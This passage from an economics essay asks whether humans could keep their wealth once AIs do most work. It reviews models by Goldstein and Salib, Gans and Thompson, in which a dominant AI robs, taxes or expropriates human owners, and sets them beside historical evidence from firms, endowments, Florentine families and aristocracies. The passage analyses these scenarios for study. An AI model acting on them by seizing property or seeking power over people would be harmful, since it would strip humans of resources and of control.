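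Goldstein and Salib reply that this argument relies too heavily on the study of oil states. A Gulf government owns the oil and needs only a few people to extract and sell it. If private citizens owned the AIs, the government would depend for revenue on those citizens, who could refuse to pay or shut down production, much as workers can strike. Redistribution would also give ordinary people money to spend, so companies would still have reason to make what they wanted.

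The comparison with a strike is doubtful. A government can't easily replace the labor that striking workers withhold, but if owners ordered their AIs to stop, a government with loyal AI police could seize the machines and order them to start again. The owners' threat would be stronger while humans still held many of the jobs in the army, the courts and the tax office, because those officials might refuse to carry out the seizure.

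Goldstein and Salib also consider a world in which one private company owns all the AI labor. They think voters could easily expropriate the company and share out the proceeds. This would keep the government responsive to voters, but ordinary people would be relying on their power to take property rather than on secure property rights. If AIs later became a majority of voters, they could expropriate human owners in the same way.

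### Losing property by lawful means

An AI majority might be able to take most human wealth through taxes, without expropriating anyone. Even secure property rights allow known and limited taxes, and a tax can have this effect even if it applies equally to everyone.

Suppose humans own 99 percent of all wealth, but AIs have copied themselves so often that humans are only 1 percent of the population. Parliament taxes all wealth at 2 percent a year and gives every human and AI an equal payment. This is much like the tax that could limit inequality among humans, except that AIs now count as people. If everyone earns the same return and saves the payments, the human share *s* changes at the rate

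d*s*/d*t* = −0.02(*s* − 0.01)

It falls to 50 percent in about 35 years and to 14 percent in a century, on its way to 1 percent.

A land tax could work much faster. If humans mostly owned land and AIs mostly owned machines, a tax on land would fall mainly on humans, even if the law didn't mention them. A permanent tax of 90 percent on land rents would cut the price of land by about 90 percent as soon as people expected it, because buyers pay only for the rent they can keep. Many economists like land taxes, since nobody can respond by producing less land. An AI majority could therefore defend the tax as good policy, and some humans would agree.

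Goldstein and Salib recognize that AI voters could vastly outnumber human ones. Whoever could afford the most computing power could create the most voters and in effect buy elections. They suggest denying the vote to AIs that merely follow a particular person's wishes, capping AIs' combined share of the vote, or limiting how fast AIs can reproduce. They would put these rules in a constitution that an ordinary majority could not change. In their earlier article, they also oppose giving AIs a right to copy themselves freely or to improve themselves, because a sudden gain in AI strength could upset the balance that makes trade attractive.

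Salib and Goldstein doubt that owners need the vote to keep their property. Foreign companies and immigrants often can't vote, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their property becomes worthless, because the country would lose the benefits of doing business with them. They use this example to argue that AIs could own property safely without political rights. The example would reassure outvoted humans only if AIs still gained from doing business with them. It also applies less well to land, because companies can leave a country that treats them badly but land can't be moved.

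### The jungle economy

Economists have also modeled worlds without courts. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans 2018) adapts the "jungle economy" of Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, in which everyone is ranked by strength and can take everything from anyone weaker. If an AI is stronger than every human and always has a use for more resources, the only stable outcome is that it takes everything.

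This conclusion follows almost directly from the basic model's assumptions that using force takes no resources and that the weak can't join together against the strong. But police forces and armies are groups of people who are stronger together than any robber, so the model leaves out the main way real societies protect property. It describes what would happen if that protection had already failed, or if one AI were stronger than everyone else combined.

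Gans then supposes that the AI starts weak and has to pay for each increase in power. It ends up taking everything if every increase brings in more than it costs. For example, if 100 people each own one unit of wealth and overpowering the *n*th weakest costs *n*/50 units, the AI stops at about the fiftieth, because the next would cost more than one unit. If it costs *n*/200 units, the AI robs all 100. To take everything, the AI must also be able to rob the weak cheaply enough to pay for robbing the strong. Anything that makes seizure more expensive therefore helps protect human property, even if it leaves humans much weaker than AIs, and it helps most if it protects the people who are easiest to rob.

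Gans argues that an AI might not seek power if it could become much more powerful only by switching on a second AI that specializes in gaining power. If a paperclip-making AI did this, the second AI would soon be stronger than it, and would take everything and use none of it to make paperclips. The paperclip-maker therefore wouldn't switch on the second AI, for the same reason that humans should hesitate to build the paperclip-maker.

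This protection disappears if the first AI can gain power by itself, or if it knows how to build a specialist that stays loyal. It may also be weak for growth-maximizers, which could accept a successor that grows faster than they do. Armies also have reasons to build power-seeking AIs, even if no paperclip-maker does.

### When a dominant AI steals, taxes or trades

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, asks how an AI that gives human welfare no weight would treat people who own something it wants, such as zinc. Thompson considers a series of cases in which the humans' position gets progressively worse.

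| Humans' position | What the AI does | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| They can punish theft | Trades | Punishing the AI costs humans less than the theft would |
| They can't punish it, but can move to a rival AI's territory | Takes a little at a time | The AI is patient enough |
| They can neither punish it nor leave | Taxes them | The AI is patient enough |
| The AI has only one chance to rob them | Pays in advance for future goods | Humans otherwise produce only what they need to live |

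The same calculation applies to both cases that require patience. If the AI steals everything, it gets *S* this year and a smaller amount *s* in every later year, because people leave or stop producing. If it takes only a moderate amount, it gets *T* every year. Let *δ* be the value the AI puts on next year's zinc as a fraction of this year's. It holds back when

*δ* ≥ (*S* − *T*) / (*S* − *s*)

If stealing brings in 100 units now and 10 a year afterward, while taxing brings in 40 every year, the discount factor *δ* must be at least two-thirds for taxing to be worth as much as stealing. Most people are more patient than that, and Thompson expects an AI that could live for a very long time to be more patient still. Giving AIs only short-term goals to make them safer could therefore backfire, because a powerful but impatient AI would rather steal than tax.

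In the last row, the AI has no lasting interest in the people it meets. Thompson draws here on studies of bandits in precolonial Africa. Producers who expect robbery can make so little that robbing them isn't worthwhile. A robber who wants more has to pay for goods that haven't been made yet, because those can't be stolen.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three things at once. Humans can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient.

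The model leaves out a fourth condition because it assumes that *T* is larger than *s*, meaning that people left with some of their zinc produce more for the AI than it could get after robbing them. Thompson defends this assumption by arguing that the AI has better uses for its time than mining. But if the AI could seize the mines and run them with its own machines, *s* might be 50 while *T* was 40. Stealing would then bring in more every year, so the AI would steal however patient it was. Salib and Goldstein's argument has the same weakness when the AI is short of energy.

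Humans may lose their share of total wealth even when the model turns out well for them. An AI that took 2 percent of human wealth every year would treat people far better than a thief who took everything, but the human share would still shrink. People might live comfortably throughout, because their wealth could keep growing.

### What insecure owners do with a copied strategy

Christiano's copied business differs from the original only in paying its profits into a different bank account. If someone empties that account, the copy's owner loses the profits, however well the business did.

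Weak enforcement can also stop people from copying an AI's strategy. A factory might cost 100 units to build and pay 300 after ten years. An AI whose property is safe should build it. A human owner with a 15 percent chance of seizure each year has only a 20 percent chance of still owning the factory when it pays, so the expected payment is 59 units, less than the cost. The human might sensibly choose something that pays quickly or is easy to hide, such as gold. The human then earns a lower return than the AI, even though they know what the AI is doing.

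Insecure owners also have less reason to save. In the simplest model of saving, a household that would otherwise spend 2 percent of its wealth each year spends 3 percent if it faces a 1 percent yearly chance of losing everything, because it may lose what it saves. Across many such households, seizures take another 1 percent of wealth a year on average. The group therefore falls behind a growth-maximizer whose property is secure by four percentage points a year instead of two. If the group began with 99 percent of all wealth, its share would fall to half in about 115 years instead of 230.

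When property is insecure, force becomes a good investment. An owner with 100 units and a 5 percent yearly risk of losing them might pay up to 5 units a year for perfect protection, which would use up half of a 10 percent return. Owners can also profit by using weapons to take other people's property. If a unit spent on weapons brings in more than a unit spent on factories, a growth-maximizer will buy weapons, and its neighbors will have to arm themselves or lose what they have. Selection then favors owners who are good at fighting as well as those who save and invest well, and much of the world's wealth goes into weapons that produce nothing.

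People could also try to copy this strategy, but Taylor's theorem would guarantee their share only if they were no easier to rob than AIs. Humans would have trouble meeting that condition, because an engineered virus could kill a human owner, while an AI might have backup copies in a dozen countries.

Humans would need AI guards to fight for them, and a guard strong enough to stop other AIs would also be strong enough to rob its employer. At first, while humans held most of the world's wealth, they could pay for more guards than anyone else. Whether this made them safer would depend on whether the guards were aligned and whether humans could tell.

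## What firms, fortunes and confiscations have shown

There is historical evidence on each term of the share equation, because people have copied, outsaved and robbed their rivals for centuries, but none of it involves owners as capable as advanced AIs. Studies of factories and countries show how quickly people copy better methods, which affects *r*. University funds and old families show how differences in returns and spending affect wealth over time. The best evidence on *x* comes from landowners who lost the power to defend their estates.

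### Factories that did not copy their neighbors

Plants that make the same product differ widely in how much labor, machinery and materials they use to make it, which would not happen if firms copied each other well. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010) reports that in the average narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes 1.92 times as much from the same measured inputs as a plant at the 10th. In China and India, the ratio is more than five.

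Differences in methods may not explain all of this gap. A plant can look productive because it has better workers than researchers have recorded. Researchers also usually measure output by sales, so a plant that charges high prices because it lacks local competitors looks productive too. But prices can't explain the whole gap, because the gap is even wider in studies that count physical products.

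A plant typically keeps 60 to 80 percent of its productivity lead or deficit from one year to the next. At that rate, 8 to 33 percent would remain after five years. Syverson reasonably calls these differences persistent, but they last a short time compared with the decades over which shares of wealth change.

A randomized trial is a better test of whether a worse plant could have copied a better one, since a gap between the two doesn't prove it. In *Do Management Interventions Last?*, Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2018) describe such a trial among Indian textile firms and what they found when they went back years later. The trial began in 2008 with 28 plants belonging to 17 family-owned firms near Mumbai. The firms wove cotton cloth and averaged about 270 employees. Consultants spent a month studying each plant and recommended changes from a list of 38 practices standard in American, European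 and Japanese factories, such as servicing looms before they break. A randomly chosen group of firms then got four more months of help making the changes.

Plants that got the extra help adopted another 38 percent of the practices on the list, while the others adopted another 12 percent. Productivity in the first group rose by 16.6 percent relative to the second. Profits roughly doubled, rising by an estimated $325,000 a year per plant. The average firm had $8.5 million in assets, so for a firm that size with two plants, the improvement would be worth more than 7 percent of its assets every year. If one of two equally rich owners had that advantage and could keep reinvesting at the same rate, that owner would have 90 percent of their combined wealth in about 29 years.

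These methods weren't secret, and the firms had been in business for 20 years on average. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2011), in *Does Management Matter?*, conclude that firms hadn't adopted them mainly because they lacked information. Many had never heard of the practices or didn't know what they were worth. Badly run firms also survived because obstacles to starting and expanding firms limited competition. A firm with much higher returns than its rivals therefore doesn't always become wealthier than them, because it must also be able to expand.

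When the consultants returned in 2017, the plants that had received the extra help were using 46 percent of the practices, down from 60 percent at the end of the trial but still well above the 25 percent they started with. The firms had also copied many practices to their other plants, which had caught up. But the practices had hardly spread between firms, and the researchers found no firm in the comparison group that said it had learned from one that got the extra help. Plants dropped practices most often because a new manager had taken over. With only 17 firms, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between copying within firms and copying between them is large.

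### How long countries took to adopt inventions

Countries have been slow to copy too. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average. They estimated each adoption date from how use of the technology later grew. In a 2008 version of the paper, they attribute at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries to the timing of adoption.

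Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries. The average lag was 41 years, but it was much shorter for recent inventions.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average years until adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
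| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

These lags start at the date of invention, so they are longer than the copy lag, which starts when the leader first uses the technology. For personal computers, Fink and colleagues also give a figure closer to a copy lag. Vietnam reached the 1980 American level in 1994, fourteen years later.

Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted technologies, while falling further behind in how much they used them. Mobile networks seem to be an exception. Fink and colleagues find that developing countries match or exceed rich ones, but their data for these networks count everyone who lives within range of a signal, including people who may not own a phone or be able to afford the service.

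AI should remove some of these obstacles. A factory owner who rents an AI manager doesn't have to learn the manager's methods, and the AI won't take them to another job. One company can run the same AI in every plant, so copying could be as easy between firms as it was within the Indian ones. The best downloadable models are only months behind the leading ones.

But even a short lag can leave a follower far behind if growth is fast. A follower 45 years behind a leader whose wealth grows at 2 percent a year has about 41 percent as much wealth. If the leader's wealth grew at 100 percent a year, compounded continuously, a lag of eleven months would leave the follower with about the same share. The difference in ability could also be far larger than any between two textile plants. An owner who ignored much better AI might have nothing left to sell, whereas one who ignored better looms in 2008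 might still have made half as much cloth as a rival.

Some of the Indian owners' reasons for not copying could persist even if software is cheap. Many directors were skeptical at first and agreed to larger changes only after small trials had worked. People who distrust AI may also have good reasons to be cautious, but they could fall far behind while they decide.

### University funds with good and bad returns

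Universities invest gifts in endowments, funds meant to last forever. An endowment is therefore the closest human equivalent to an owner that never dies. Piketty found that the largest American endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010. The advantage of size is less clear in more recent figures.

Cambridge Associates' *Annual Review of Endowments* (2026) covers 326 of the investment firm's endowment clients. Their median return in the year to June 2025 was 11.7 percent, and the median for every size group, from funds under $200 million to those over $3 billion, was within 0.7 percentage points of that. Some of the richest endowments did better. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Princeton Endowment Earns 11% Return, Reaches $36.4 Billion* gives returns of 14.8 percent for MIT and 14.3 percent for Stanford, against a median of 10.8 percent for 39 colleges and universities.

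A single year is weak evidence, as Princeton's results show. Its endowment earned 46.9 percent in 2021, lost a little in each of the next two years, then gained 3.9 percent and 11 percent. That comes to about 10.4 percent a year over five years. According to CIO's *In ‘Turbulent Year,’ University Endowments Report Average 10.9% Return*, the average for 657 endowments over the same period was 10.2 percent.

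What a fund invested in mattered more over ten years. Cambridge Associates found that endowments with more than 40 percent of their money in private investments, such as young companies not listed on a stock exchange, had a median return of 9.3 percent a year. The median was 7.1 percent for those with less than 10 percent in such investments. A dollar grows to $2.43 in ten years at the first rate and to $1.99 at the second.

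Small funds hold much less of this kind of investment. Endowments under $50 million had 11.9 percent of their money in "alternative" strategies, which include private investments and hedge funds, according to NACUBO and Commonfund's *Summary Asset Allocations for U.S. College and University Endowments and Affiliated Foundations* (2026). CIO reports a share of 54.5 percent for all endowment money, most of which belongs to large funds.

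A small fund might not gain two points a year by buying private investments. Results vary much more among managers of private funds than among managers of public ones, and the universities that invested most heavily in private funds may have had access to the best managers. A mix of 70 percent global stocks and 30 percent American bonds, which almost anyone can buy, returned 8 percent a year over the decade, more than the median endowment. Over the last three years of the decade, only 8 percent of endowments beat this mix.

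So the typical small investor can already match the typical large one, except in investments closed to small investors. If the leading AI companies stayed private, that exception could matter more than everything else.

### Spending and gifts

Endowments also show how much an owner can grow while spending steadily. They paid out about 5 percent of their value in fiscal 2025. Cambridge Associates' *Fiscal Year 2025 College and University Investment Pool Returns* reports a median return of only 0.8 percent a year over ten years, after spending and inflation. The American economy grew by more than 2 percent a year over those years. Endowments kept up because of gifts and other payments. With these included, the median endowment grew by 3.5 percent a year after inflation.

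Most households depend on wages the way universities depend on gifts. Trammell and Patel cite Dynan and colleagues (2004) and Saez and Zucman (2016) as evidence that the rich have tended to save more than the poor. Economists usually express saving as a fraction of income, but *c* in the share equation is spending as a fraction of wealth, and these measures can give very different impressions.

Suppose one household earns $60,000 a year in wages, spends $57,000 and has $50,000 in savings. Another has $20 million, earns $1 million a year from it and spends $700,000. The first saves 5 percent of its income and the second 30 percent. As a share of its wealth, however, the first household spends 114 percent a year and the second 3.5 percent. Without its wages, the first household would run out of savings in less than a year.

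Past saving rates therefore understate how much the gap between rich and poor could grow once AI does nearly all the work. We can't use them to predict how people would behave then, because a household that knew its wages were about to disappear would probably spend less. They also don't show that wealth makes people save, since some people are rich because they saved.

### Six centuries of Florentine families

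Few fortunes have lasted as long as the universities' endowments are meant to. In 1427, the government of Florence surveyed its citizens' property for tax. In *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, Barone and Mocetti (2021) compared this survey with the city's tax records from 2011. They couldn't trace family trees, so they matched people by surname. About 800 surnames appear in both sets of records, and about 52,000 modern taxpayers have one of them.

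People whose surname belonged to a rich family in 1427 (at the 90th percentile of wealth) now have about 12 percent more wealth than people whose surname belonged to a poor one (at the 10th percentile). For earnings, the difference is about 5 percent. To test whether this was chance, Barone and Mocetti shuffled the modern surnames at random a million times. Fewer than 1 percent of the shuffles produced a link as strong as the real one.

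A small part of the advantage remains after nearly six centuries, which is remarkable because economists had expected such advantages to disappear within a few generations. The estimates imply that if one surname was a hundred times richer than another in 1427, people who have it now are only about 12 percent richer. For the gap to shrink that much, wealth per person must have grown about 0.8 percentage points a year more slowly under the richer name. Many of the differences in spending between patient and impatient owners would have a larger effect than that.

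The true link is probably somewhat stronger. Unrelated people can share a surname, and the link became slightly stronger when Barone and Mocetti gave more weight to rare or typically Florentine names. They also estimated modern wealth from real estate income, so they could have missed families that had moved their fortunes into stocks, and they did miss families that had moved away.

These figures also measure wealth per person, whereas selection depends on a group's total wealth. If a rich couple divide their fortune among four children, each child is poorer than the parents, but the family has lost nothing. The study can't show how much of the rich families' decline came from this kind of division and how much from spending, taxes, wars or bad investments.

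Several of these causes could become weaker. Barone and Mocetti found that families kept their economic position much more reliably in the fifteenth century than they do now, so the rate at which fortunes fade can change. Trammell and Patel point out that new entrepreneurs now limit old fortunes' share of wealth, because founders and early employees own much of a growing firm. If the entrepreneurs were AIs, rich families could own them and leave them to their children, so the new fortunes would go to families that were already rich. An AI-managed trust might also never divide its money, go to war or let a careless heir spend it.

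Florence is therefore a poor guide to how long a fortune would last after full automation. It is better evidence that something would have to change for a fortune to last, because the leading families of 1427 had an enormous head start and ordinary inheritance wasn't enough to preserve it.

### Landowners who lost their power

Real aristocracies, to which Beren Millidge compares human owners in an AI economy, have fared very differently after losing their power.

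In the 1870s, about 7,000 families owned roughly four-fifths of the land in the British Isles. They dominated Parliament, and until 1871 rich families could buy their sons commissions as army officers. Over the next few decades, cheap grain from America pushed down farm rents, industry produced larger fortunes than farming, and in 1911 the House of Lords lost its power to veto most laws. Many families sold their estates. But in Great Britain nobody took the land by force, and some of the families are still among the country's richest. When the sixth Duke of Westminster died in 2016, his family's fortune was worth roughly £9 billion. It was based on former farmland that is now some of the most expensive property in London.

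British landowners had several advantages. The laws that protected a duke's estate also protected factories, shops and private houses, so many people who disliked dukes had reason to support those laws. Rich manufacturers bought country estates, and aristocrats married heiresses and joined company boards, which made old and new property harder to tell apart. The landowners' decline was also slow enough for families to sell land and buy something more profitable.

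They still paid heavy taxes. A tax on large estates at death, introduced in 1894 with a top rate of 8 percent, reached 80 percent in 1949. If an owner dies every 30 years, an 80 percent tax at each death has the same effect as an *x* of about 5.4 percentage points a year in the share equation. Families reduced the bill by giving property away early or putting it in trusts. Britain now charges many trusts up to 6 percent every ten years instead, or about 0.6 points a year.

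Parliament also forced some landlords to sell. A 1967 law gave many people with long leases the right to buy the land under their houses, at a price that could be well below market value. The Duke of Westminster's trustees, who had to sell about 80 London properties under the law, challenged it at the European Court of Human Rights and lost in 1986. The family stayed extremely rich, but it couldn't stop a majority from changing the terms on which it owned land.

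Landowners as a group probably lost most of their share of British wealth, even where individual families grew richer. The richest 1 percent of people in Britain, who included most of the great landowners, owned around two-thirds of all personal wealth before the First World War and around a fifth by the 1980s.

In Ireland, landlords faced tenants who were much more hostile and refused to pay rent. The British government ended the conflict largely by buying the landlords out. Under a 1903 law, it lent tenants the money to buy their farms and paid landlords a 12 percent bonus on the price. Most of the estates passed to the people who farmed them, but the landlords received money they could invest elsewhere. This was possible because the British state was still strong enough to enforce a bargain and rich enough to help pay for it.

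Russian nobles had no such protection. They had sold about half their land between the end of serfdom in 1861 and the First World War, so their economic importance was already falling. In 1917 the monarchy collapsed and peasants began to seize estates. The new government depended on an army made up mostly of peasants, many of whom wanted the land. In November the Bolsheviks took power and abolished private ownership of land without compensation. Nobles who had already sold their land but kept the money in Russia weren't safe either, because the Bolsheviks soon nationalized the banks and canceled the state's debts. Those who had money abroad could keep it.

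The Russian case is a problem for Assadi's argument that AIs would leave human property alone for fear of losing their own next. The peasants who seized landowners' land in 1917 would have had good reason to fear the precedent, but they seized it anyway. Starting in 1929, the Soviet government forced peasants to give up their farms to collectives, and millions died in the famine that followed.

One reason is that many peasants didn't think they were setting a precedent that could be used against them. They believed that land should belong to the people who worked it, which threatened nobles but not peasants. Their rule is close to Daniel Filan's suggestion that AIs could agree to take property only from owners who do no useful work. But it couldn't bind a government that later had its own reasons for taking the peasants' land. AIs might foresee this better than Russian peasants did, which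 would make Assadi's argument stronger for AIs.

We can't estimate from a few cases how often powerless owners lose their property, and Britain and Russia differed in many other ways, including Russia's defeat in war. But the comparison suggests that owners' safety depends partly on whether their guards would gain from a seizure. British soldiers and police had little to gain from breaking up a duke's estate, while many Russian soldiers expected to get some of the land. Human owners would be in more danger if their AI guards stood to receive what they were guarding, and in less danger if the guards held shares in the same companies and relied on the same courts.

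Human owners would also lack some of the advantages that British aristocrats had. An aristocrat whose rents were falling could understand what was happening, hire an honest lawyer and go into banking. Someone who depended on much more capable AIs might be unable to judge the danger or the advice. British landowners had about a century to adapt, but an AI economy that doubled every year might give people less than a decade.
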